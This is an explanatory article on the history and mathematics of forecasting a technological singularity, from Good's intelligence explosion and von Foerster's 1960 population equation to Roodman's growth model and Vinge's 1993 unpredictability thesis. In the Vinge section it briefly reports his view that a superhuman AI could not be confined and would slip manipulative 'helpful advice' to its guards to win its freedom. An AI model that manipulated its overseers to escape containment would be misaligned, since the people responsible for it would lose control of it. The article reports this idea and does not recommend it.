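# Forecasting the technological singularity and the world after it

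## What a technological singularity is and what it means to forecast one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier ways of predicting human affairs stop working. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, through machines that design better machines. The idea came from mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s. For decades it appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, before forecasters began to make numerical forecasts of it. By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were saying publicly that the singularity had begun or was close.

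If the singularity is by definition the point at which the old ways of predicting stop working, it is unclear what a forecast about the years after it could be based on. Some writers conclude that nobody can say anything about those years. Others reply that people make plans for 2050 anyway, and since every such plan contains a guess about the world of 2050, the planners might as well write the guess down.

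### From a formula to a claim about history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula gives infinity or has no value. One example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. If x is the time left until some date, 1/x describes a quantity that passes every finite level before that date. On a graph, its curve bends up towards a vertical line. Ord (2026) uses the word in this sense in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Exponential growth has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite on any given date, however large it becomes. Reaching infinity by a fixed date requires faster growth, such as hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

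Hardly anyone expects a real infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature, one of them "infinite progress", and noted that few people, if any, thought that one plausible. When physicists meet an infinity in a model, they usually conclude that the model must fail there and that some process it left out must take over. On this reading, a growth curve that runs to infinity in a certain year is evidence that something will change before that year, but it doesn't show what.

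Ulam (1958) applied the mathematical term to history in *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay for one of the founders of computing. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be carrying humanity towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, not quoting von Neumann. In mathematics, an essential singularity differs from a point where a curve shoots up to infinity, because the function approaches no single value near it, not even infinity. For example, e^(1/x) grows without limit as x approaches zero from above but falls to zero as x approaches from below. It is now impossible to know whether either man meant the term in this technical sense.

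Ulam added a page later that von Neumann liked to forecast politics, drawing on an enormous knowledge of history. Von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading up to it were mostly right. After the war, he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, but none did.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Von Neumann's remark contains no mechanism. The British statistician I. J. Good supplied one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a sufficiently clever machine would set off an "intelligence explosion": it would design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Writers now commonly use the term for a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, each generation arriving faster than the last. Good's own version takes three sentences and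 does not mention the pace. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out a step that Good had left implicit (the fourth one below), and with it the argument runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer of machines than any person.
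4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine is among the things people can design. A better designer can produce something better than the best of those things, and therefore something better than itself.
5. The successor is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to it, and to its successor.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes this condition when quoting the passage, but many later quotations drop it.

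Several of the argument's assumptions can be disputed. It assumes that intelligence is a single thing, or nearly so, so that one system can have more of it than another. Chalmers grants this for the sake of argument and admits that some people will not. Step 4 assumes that a system can be more intelligent than the best one humans can design. Chalmers finds that likely, since it would be odd if human brains were close to the physical limits of intelligence.

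The larger gap in Good's argument is that machines can keep improving without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers by 10 points on some scale, its successor adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every generation beats the last, as Good's reasoning requires, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. The argument also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Successors might arrive every month, or each might take ten times as long as the one before. Chalmers partly addresses the problem by qualifying his claims. In his version, human-level AI arrives "before long", better-than-human AI "soon after" and superintelligence soon after that, but "soon" can mean decades, and the argument holds only if no disaster, ban or loss of interest prevents it.

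In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff calculated how quickly the loop could run, using a toy model that Ord retells. In the model, computer speeds double every two years, and AI systems then take over the research that produces the doublings. The first doubling after that still takes two years, but it also makes the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Ord's general rule for a loop that works in steps like these is that the growing quantity reaches infinity by a finite date exactly when the durations of the steps add up to a finite time and the total gain grows without limit.

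A minimum duration for each doubling is therefore enough to remove the singularity. If no new generation of chips can appear in less than a month, however fast the designers think, Solomonoff's doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each from then on. Growth is then exponential and never becomes infinite in finite time, but it still amounts to twelve doublings, or a factor of 4,096, every year. So for people living through the result, the mathematical question of whether a singularity can occur matters less than it seems.

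### Three things under one name

Solomonoff's machines get faster without getting more intelligent, which shows that "singularity" covers more than one idea. Sandberg sorted most of the nine meanings into three groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence, and a horizon past which nobody can predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), had made much the same distinctions and complained about people who mash the ideas into "Singularity paste". The ideas often appear together, but each can also occur alone.

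Very fast change can be predictable, and it doesn't require superintelligence. Ordinary human minds doubled computing power every year and a half or two years for about half a century, and engineers planned around the doublings. Human minds also sped up the growth of the whole economy. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that output doubled every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every fifteen years in the industrial era.

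Superintelligence could arrive slowly. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch of Yudkowsky's, in which human ability stays constant and machine ability rises along a straight line. If people stand at 100 and machines start at 40 and gain 2 points a year, machines draw level in thirty years and then pull ahead. Their progress never accelerates, so extending the line is enough to predict the crossing date. If the owners then kept the machines to one closed task, such as checking proofs, life outside would stay about as predictable as before. This scenario is coherent, though Vinge thought such confinement would fail in practice, and he may be right.

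The future can become unpredictable for reasons that have nothing to do with machines, as it did in Budapest in 1914. Ulam describes the city of von Neumann's childhood as the second capital of an empire, and a few years later as the main town of a small country whose economic and social order the First World War had shattered. A family living there in 1913 could hardly have planned for life in 1920.

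Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong versions of the three ideas contradict each other. Someone who extends today's curve of computing speeds to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes both that such AI will not change the pace of progress and that people can foresee what minds cleverer than their own will do. The second assumption conflicts with the unpredictability thesis, the claim that people living before a singularity cannot know what the world will be like after it. Vinge made this thesis famous in 1993, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined it in 1998. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to a singularity, and thought that without them rapid progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches". Chalmers reserves the word for Good's feedback loop. Someone who gives a "30% chance of a singularity by 2040" may therefore mean any of three different things.

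Superintelligence usually means an AI far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Chalmers requires it to be at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse, a standard that is hard to check.

### What a forecast is

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to a statement that will turn out true or false. The statement has to be definite, and loose claims about the singularity are not. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was in the singularity. Demis Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, has said that humanity is in its foothills. The two men may be describing the same facts, but there is no way to tell without a written test for what counts as the singularity.

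Forecasting questions therefore come with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the answer. Most questions about the future of AI avoid the word "singularity" and ask instead about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI able to do most cognitive work that people do. These questions still need a test for whether an AI counts as AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says it is hard to judge how close AGI is in large part because it is unclear how to measure general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists rival definitions in a table and rejects most of them, including Hassabis's definition of AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

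*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the more checkable definitions. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics, vision and long-term memory, and gives each ability ten points. A system with all 100 points is an AGI. A machine that could prove any provable theorem would get ten points for mathematics but would still not qualify if it lacked long-term memory. Two forecasts of AGI can differ by decades just because they use different definitions. For example, a forecaster who expects machines that reason very well but remember poorly should give a later date under this definition than under one based on economic output.

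Many of the forecasts that matter most for the years after AGI are conditional. The conditional probability of X given S, written P(X|S), is the probability of X supposing that S happens. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them AGI arrives by 2040, and in 30 of those 40 the world economy doubles within the next five years. Then

P(X|S) = P(X and S) / P(S) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%.

The 60 futures without AGI do not affect the answer, so a sceptic who thinks AGI by 2040 is only 4% likely can also say 75%. The two forecasters then agree on how likely the doubling is if AGI arrives, but disagree on how likely AGI is. The 75% does not show that AGI causes the doubling, because a peaceful and rich world might be more likely to produce both. Organisers can ask forecasters for this kind of probability directly with a conditional question, such as "Five years after AGI, will X be true?" If the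 condition is never met, the organisers annul the question, which means they cancel it without scoring it.

Ordinary forecasts are simple to score. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is the best possible score and 1 is the worst. Vinge quotes Good as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. If that means 60%, his score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, because nobody built one. A forecast of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25.

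The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Exaggerated confidence and excessive caution both make the expected score worse. Suppose Good believed 60%. If he stated 60%, he would expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If he exaggerated to 90%, he would expect 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, which is worse.

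A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 40% chance often happen. Calibration is a better check. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the statements they rated at 70% come true, about 20% of those rated at 20%, and so on. Checking this takes at least dozens of resolved questions. A singularity would happen at most once, so even the best forecasters' track records are based on other events, such as elections, wars and price changes, and it is unclear how much of that skill carries over.

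### Two questions

In his paper, Good gives a rough date for the first ultraintelligent machine but declines to predict how later machines, all designed by other machines, would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Most guesses have been about whether and when a singularity will happen. In the ones Chalmers collected, Good expected his machine by 2000, Yudkowsky (writing in 1996) a singularity by 2021, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. The first two dates have passed without the predicted events, and Yudkowsky had marked his essay obsolete long before 2021. Chalmers himself put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half.

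What the world will be like after a singularity is a separate question, and a person can hold firm views on one and none on the other. People ask it because they already act on assumptions about the answer. Someone who pays into a pension in 2026 assumes that money will still buy things in 2060, and a legislature that writes liability rules for AI assumes that courts will be able to enforce them. Safety researchers choose which dangers to work on by guessing which ones would exist in a world with superintelligence.

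## The 1960 equation that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

The best-known date for a mathematical singularity came from a study of human population. On 4 November 1960, the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity in late 2026. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

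The paper was partly a joke. The date, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday, and Time (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite number of people. He had trained as a stage magician and always played the showman in public. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern reports from von Foerster's papers that humanity was originally going to "choke" on that day. The papers also show that von Foerster wrote a withering reply to a critical letter, then hurriedly revised it when *Science* told him the letter was a joke too. But the mathematics was sound, and for about thirty years it predicted population better than most demographers did.

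### Growth that feeds on itself

If each person adds the same number of people per year on average, a population of N people grows at the rate dN/dt = a·N, which is exponential growth. Ecologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because animals in a crowded place compete for food. The population then levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his students argued that humans are different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against hunger, disease and weather, so growth per head might rise with numbers. They tried the assumption that growth per head equals a·N^(1/k), which gives

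dN/dt = a·N^(1+1/k),

where a and k are constants to estimate from data.

The equation is easy to solve by following N^(−1/k), which gets smaller as N gets larger. Its rate of change is −(1/k)·N^(−1/k−1)·dN/dt, and substituting the equation for dN/dt turns this into −a/k, a constant. So N^(−1/k) falls along a straight line and reaches zero on some date t0. N is infinite on that date. Written out for N, the solution is

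N = K/(t0 − t)^k, with K = (k/a)^k.

This is hyperbolic growth. In the simplest case, k = 1, the population multiplied by the years remaining is constant, so the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. For any k, the population grows at a yearly rate of k/(t0 − t).

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found the best-fitting constants by least squares:

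- t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average. The decimal .87 does fall in the middle of November, but with a margin of five and a half years either way the day means nothing. Since k is almost 1, the population doubles in about half the time left. (The paper prints the doubling time as 0.445 times the years remaining. This looks like a slip, because the authors' own formula, 1 − 2^(−1/k), gives 0.503.)

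"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also estimates how accurately earlier rulers could have dated doomsday from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Extended into the past, the formula gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as the paper itself points out.

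### The forecast and the actual population

The table sets the formula beside the real population, with the yearly growth rate that the formula needs at each date.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate the formula needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | about 4 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | a little over 6 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 | 14% |
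| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | infinite |

The doomsday formula's population figures were, if anything, too low until around 1993, when the real population fell behind them. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay in which the economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the paper in *Science* in October 2026. He notes that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and that the formula did better. Mathematicians and demographers had written to *Science* to call the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", but textbooks went on citing the equation, usually at face value. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), a chemical-industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason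 to use pesticides, and it came up in a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971.

The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2.3% in 1963 according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, or at 2.1% in 1968 according to the economist David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). At either date, the population was growing faster than the formula required. The real rate then fell while the required rate kept rising, and from 1984 at the latest the formula needed faster growth than humanity has ever had. The extra growth in the 1960s hid this for years, and the total population was still in line with the forecast in 1990, more than twenty years after the growth rate had peaked.

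Doubling times show the break more plainly. World population took 48 years to double from 2 to 4 billion (1926 to 1974) and another 48 to reach 8 billion (1974 to 2022), according to Hart's *News just in* (2026), written on the eve of the date. Under the formula, the doubling that began in 1974 would have taken 27 years.

### Why growth slowed

The birth rate has fallen from 32 births a year per thousand people in 1960 to 16 now, and the average number of children per woman from five to 2.2, according to Hart, a mathematician. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the economic demographer Dean Spears argues that von Foerster had misunderstood where the growth came from. More children were surviving, thanks to sanitation, better food and the germ theory of disease, but families were not having many more of them. Death rates can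 fall only so far, and parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer. So the boom was a one-off transition, although its first half looked like a feedback loop that would keep accelerating.

Spears adds that population experts understood this at the time. Even if they did, their projections were too low for two decades. In the 1960s an outsider with the wrong mechanism forecast world population better than specialists with the right one, so a run of accurate forecasts is weaker evidence for a mechanism than it seems. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told the same magazine that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

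The 1960 paper in *Science* ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level, which by its calculations required halving the birth rate to a little over two children per family. Birth rates did later fall almost everywhere, but the half-joking paper probably made little difference. They fell as women gained schooling, paid work and contraception, and Spears thinks they would have fallen even without the coercive policies of China and India. On 13 November 2026, researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference" on the value of such warnings. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that they discussed other cases, such as acid rain and the ozone layer, where alarm did lead to action.

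### What infinity tells a forecaster

According to the paper's subtitle, the population will approach infinity on that date *if* it grows as it has grown for two thousand years. The Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz (2026) centres its account on this condition. The condition failed, so organisers of a forecasting tournament would have annulled the question. But readers in 1960 still needed to know how likely the condition was to hold, and a close fit to past data could not establish that.

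Because the formula reached infinity in November 2026, growth had to leave the curve before 2027. Infinity is the loosest possible limit, however, and the tightest known limit is generally the most useful, so a forecaster could have looked for an earlier deadline. Suppose that even with very high birth rates and few deaths, a population cannot double in less than twenty years. The formula's doubling time drops below twenty years when 39.7 years remain, so the curve had to fail by early 1987. A stricter assumption, that no population doubles in less than a generation of 25 years, moves the deadline to 1977.

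Famine, nuclear war, a slow levelling-off or a worldwide preference for small families would each have kept the population from following the equation to infinity. Anyone who took the date as a warning of catastrophe or a promise of a wonderful transformation was adding something that wasn't in the equation.

### One curve or several

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found no single hyperbola. Population grew exponentially at first, then somewhat faster, and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with the rise of industry and fossil fuels. The hyperbola since 1700 points to a singularity in 2030, close to the original date of 2026. Birchenall's essay makes a related point. An imaginary observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend of the Neolithic, the period when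 farming spread, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. On both accounts, von Foerster mistook the conditions of one period for a permanent law.

Yakovenko then replaces the singularity with a peak. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko's summary of the same work, describes a curve that follows the hyperbola closely until the 21st century and peaks in 2030. The curve is symmetrical about that year, so taken literally it returns the population to its 2000 level by 2060. The United Nations expects growth to continue until the mid-2080s, with a peak of about 10.3 billion. Both forecasts fit the past, so choosing between them will take a decade or two of new data. The UN's method has the advantage of counting births and deaths, the quantities that made the 1960 formula fail.

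### Roodman's version with chance

Population stopped following the hyperbola, but world output did not slow as much, and it may better measure a society's capacity to invent. Roodman therefore studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 prices) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

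A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. To account for these, Roodman used stochastic calculus, the mathematics of quantities that chance disturbs at every moment, which financial economists use to price options. In this model the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, as in von Foerster's equation, but random shocks push output up or down, and later growth starts from the new level. Roodman estimated the model's constants from the historical series, then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In a first batch of twenty, one economy reached infinity by 3000 BCE, while others had still not done so by 5000 CE.

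Infinity remained almost certain after Roodman added chance to the model, though he had hoped it would become only possible. Starting from 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, gives a less extreme reading in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, where the same model implies a 50% chance that yearly growth reaches 30% by 2043.

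Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output either, and tested the model in a way von Foerster never tested his. For each of 14 dates, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where the real figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly from the lowest simulations to the highest, but they weren't. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in about 90% of the simulations, so the industrial revolution raised output more than earlier history suggested. The four results since 1990 were low. The model therefore underestimated growth just after 1800 and overestimated it just before 2020, and the second error matters more for a forecast of 2047. Roodman's fitted trend line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of about 11% a year from 2019. Actual growth since 2019 has been roughly 3% a year.

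A probability of no explosion as small as 1 in 10^69 holds only if Roodman's model has the right form. His simulations include the randomness of history and the uncertainty about the model's constants, but not the chance that its form is wrong, which is larger than that figure by dozens of orders of magnitude.

Roodman defends the exercise as a challenge to complacency. The usual forecast, that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, relies on current details such as slowing population growth. The abstract of Roodman's longer paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, contrasts this with an "outside view", a forecast based on how often such events have happened before. That method works well for things like building projects, because there are thousands to count, but there is only one history of the world economy. Still, the model shows that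 a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. Roodman concludes that the range of possible futures is wide and includes both explosion and collapse, which is much easier to accept than the date.

### The trouble with ancient data

According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), world population figures for dates as early as 5000 BCE are estimates based on sparse archaeological remains and assumptions about farming methods, land use and population density. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures many of these studies use, joked that they did not often pull numbers out of the sky. If the estimates were made by assuming that better technology supports more people, a curve that links technology to population will fit them partly for that reason.

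Estimates of ancient output add little independent evidence. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so the output series is mostly the population series multiplied by a constant. Roodman's data are also sparse for early periods, with 5,000 years between the first two points and nine years between the last two.

The way researchers draw these graphs makes the fit look better than it is. They plot population against the years remaining until t0, both on logarithmic scales, so a hyperbola becomes a straight line and the points seem to lie on it. But the analyst has to choose t0 first, and chooses the value that makes the line straightest. The time scale also squeezes centuries of the distant past into a small space, and a 30% error in the Roman population is barely visible.

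The most reliable figures are the recent ones, and they count against the hyperbola. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer reported that larger populations had grown faster over most of the past million years. TechSpot notes that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens this relationship. The new figures cover a tiny part of the period, but they include the largest populations ever, for which the theory predicts the fastest growth. A defender can reasonably answer that the theory was right until birth control and schooling broke one of the causal links it depends on, but this gives up the claim that one law covers all of history.

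### Whether AI could restore the loop

The argument that AI could restart the acceleration depends little on the ancient data. It starts from von Foerster's loop, in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The last step in this loop broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain why the world economy sped up for ten thousand years while income per head in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate for the past 150 years.

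The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point in a 2019 essay, "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled". Societies once turned wealth into food, food into people, and some of those people into inventors, whose inventions created more wealth. Industrial societies turn wealth into machines instead, such as tractors, which can't invent anything. AI might be able to. A company could then spend its profits on more AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise its profits, and this would restore the loop even if each AI were no cleverer than a person.

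A toy model shows how strong the effect could be. It assumes that the level of technology, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = c·R·A^φ, where R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. A low φ means ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If R is fixed and φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate of technology falls over time. This is close to Davidson's view of the modern economy, in which the number of researchers must keep growing exponentially to keep growth steady.

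If AIs do all the work, R counts AIs and output is A·R. When a fixed share s of output pays for new AIs, dR/dt = s·A·R. Dividing this by the equation for technology gives dR/dA = (s/c)·A^(1−φ), so R eventually rises in proportion to A^(2−φ). Substituting that into the equation for technology makes dA/dt proportional to A², which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. Because φ cancels out, the infinity comes later if ideas get harder to find, but it is no longer prevented.

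The result depends heavily on the assumption that AIs do *all* the work. If energy, land or chip factories are limited, each extra AI adds less than the one before, and whether growth still explodes depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. If people must still do some essential step, such as taking part in a two-year drug trial, that step limits the pace however many AIs there are. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion made in 2025 and 2026 differ largely over how tight such bottlenecks are, which neither historical population figures nor the curve fitted to them can help settle.

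## The claim that nothing can be predicted past a singularity, 1993 to 1998

Von Foerster's equation gave a date when population would become infinite but did not describe the world afterward. Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that nobody could describe the world after a singularity. He had been writing about the idea since January 1983, when *Omni* magazine ran a column that he calls a "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in his list of works, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium, is the best-known version of the idea.

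The talk contains a forecast of when superhuman intelligence will arrive and an argument that people cannot know what will follow.

### A window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought the range reasonable in notes he added to the essay in 2003.

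The dates are based mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of a human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window is almost the same. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another minority suspected the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or 15 years, and a factor of ten billion 33 doublings, or 50 years. So disagreement about the brain alone could move the date from 2007 to 2042. Vinge also thought the software would probably take longer than the hardware.

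It is hard to say what would count as fulfilling the forecast. Vinge listed several possible routes to superhuman intelligence, including AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. In 1993 he thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that counts as superhuman intelligence, it existed before he gave the talk.

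The forecast also seems to be conditional, though Vinge didn't put it that way. In September 1998 he joined a mailing-list debate about the essay and ranked several scenarios by likelihood (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He put a very fast takeoff first. Second was a scenario in which there is no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. Someone who believes this should not be very surprised to reach 2031 without superhuman machines. The ranking is consistent with the dates he gave in 1993 if they mean "if it happens, it will probably happen then".

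### The symptoms on the way

Vinge was more careful than most prophets in one respect, which is that he said what people should see beforehand if he was right:

- Machines take over higher and higher levels of work, until there is true technological unemployment, with people losing work altogether instead of moving to other sectors.
- Radical ideas become commonplace faster. When Vinge began writing, a new idea took decades to spread through the culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. (He admitted that he might just be getting old.)
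- Other artists run into the trouble that science-fiction writers already had. Comic-book writers were worrying about how to draw a spectacular effect once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.
- The most effective research organisations stop suffering from shortages of scientists and engineers.
- Engineers of very large systems give up fully specified designs for methods closer to biology, with results that are not strictly predictable.

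The last two come from Vinge's 1998 replies. He suggested that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. That prediction has held up well, because since about 2012 engineers have built the leading AI systems by training neural networks, and they find out what a network can do largely by trying it, as they would with an animal.

Vinge also described signs that a singularity was not coming, including a levelling-off of hardware in the early 2000s and a series of disasters in large software projects. He summed up the disasters in a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in that power would add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would bring only steady progress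 in what computers can do. Vinge noted that some software disasters would happen whether or not a singularity was coming. Automation would likewise spread even if machines improved for a century without ever surpassing people, so its spread is better evidence of progress than of a coming singularity.

### Why there should be a wall

Vinge's argument starts with the speed of trial and error. Natural selection tests changes on real animals over generations. People can imagine an action and reject it without suffering the result, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as people have left the lower animals, and that at that point "our models must be discarded".

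He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology will actually do, used to set their galactic empires millions of years ahead. Now their extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" within decades, and even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie beyond it.

Vinge knew that speed alone wouldn't make the future unknowable. He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight. By the same reasoning, a fast human mind would get further ahead of other people without becoming strange to them. The claim that the future is unknowable therefore depends on strong superhumanity, which Vinge found hard to describe precisely.

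The evidence from fiction is weaker than it looks. A novelist needs characters, conversations and the details of everyday life, which are the hardest things to foresee about any period. A writer in 1893 could not have convincingly described an ordinary afternoon in 1993 either, even though no superhuman minds appeared in between.

### What Vinge predicted anyway

Vinge thought the world after the singularity could not be predicted, but he did make predictions about the transition to it. He expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution and to surprise even the researchers who set it off. In his notes of 2003, he distinguished a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or more than a century and leaves time to plan.

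He was confident that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards has about 19,000 years of thinking time for each week of theirs, and would surely use it to devise "helpful advice" that also led to its freedom. This is a prediction about how a superhuman mind would behave, and it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out.

Vinge thought human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the worst outcome. Minds of about human ability would still be useful, as animals are to people, and some might be so single-minded in their work that people today would put them in a mental hospital. If all went well, people might live as long as the universe, but a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. Minds would communicate at very high bandwidth, and parts of them could be copied and merged.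 Because human ethics is about separate, lasting individuals, Vinge doubted that familiar ideas of good and evil would apply, though he expected some notions of ethics to survive.

Some of these guesses may be wrong, but they are the sort of thing the essay's most famous phrase rules out.

### The exchange of 1998

Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 according to Reason's *Robin Hanson*, wanted a more searching discussion of the singularity than it usually got. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, but Good was not among them. Vinge answered each commenter, and two weeks of open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group with high hopes for radical technology.

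Vinge found the replies odd because the commenters mostly accepted that machines could match a human mind, which most people he met doubted. They instead attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Nick Bostrom divided the concept into three claims: "Verticality" (extremely fast technological progress), "Superintelligence" and "Unpredictability". Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third turned out false, it was unclear whether that would be a singularity Vinge had been wrong about or no singularity at all.

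Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, had already pointed out that if unpredictability is part of the definition, whether something counts as a singularity depends on the observer. Even if machines redesigned themselves every week and the economy grew explosively, it would not be a singularity for someone who had found a way to make meaningful forecasts. Anyone writing resolution criteria for such an event would first have to choose an observer.

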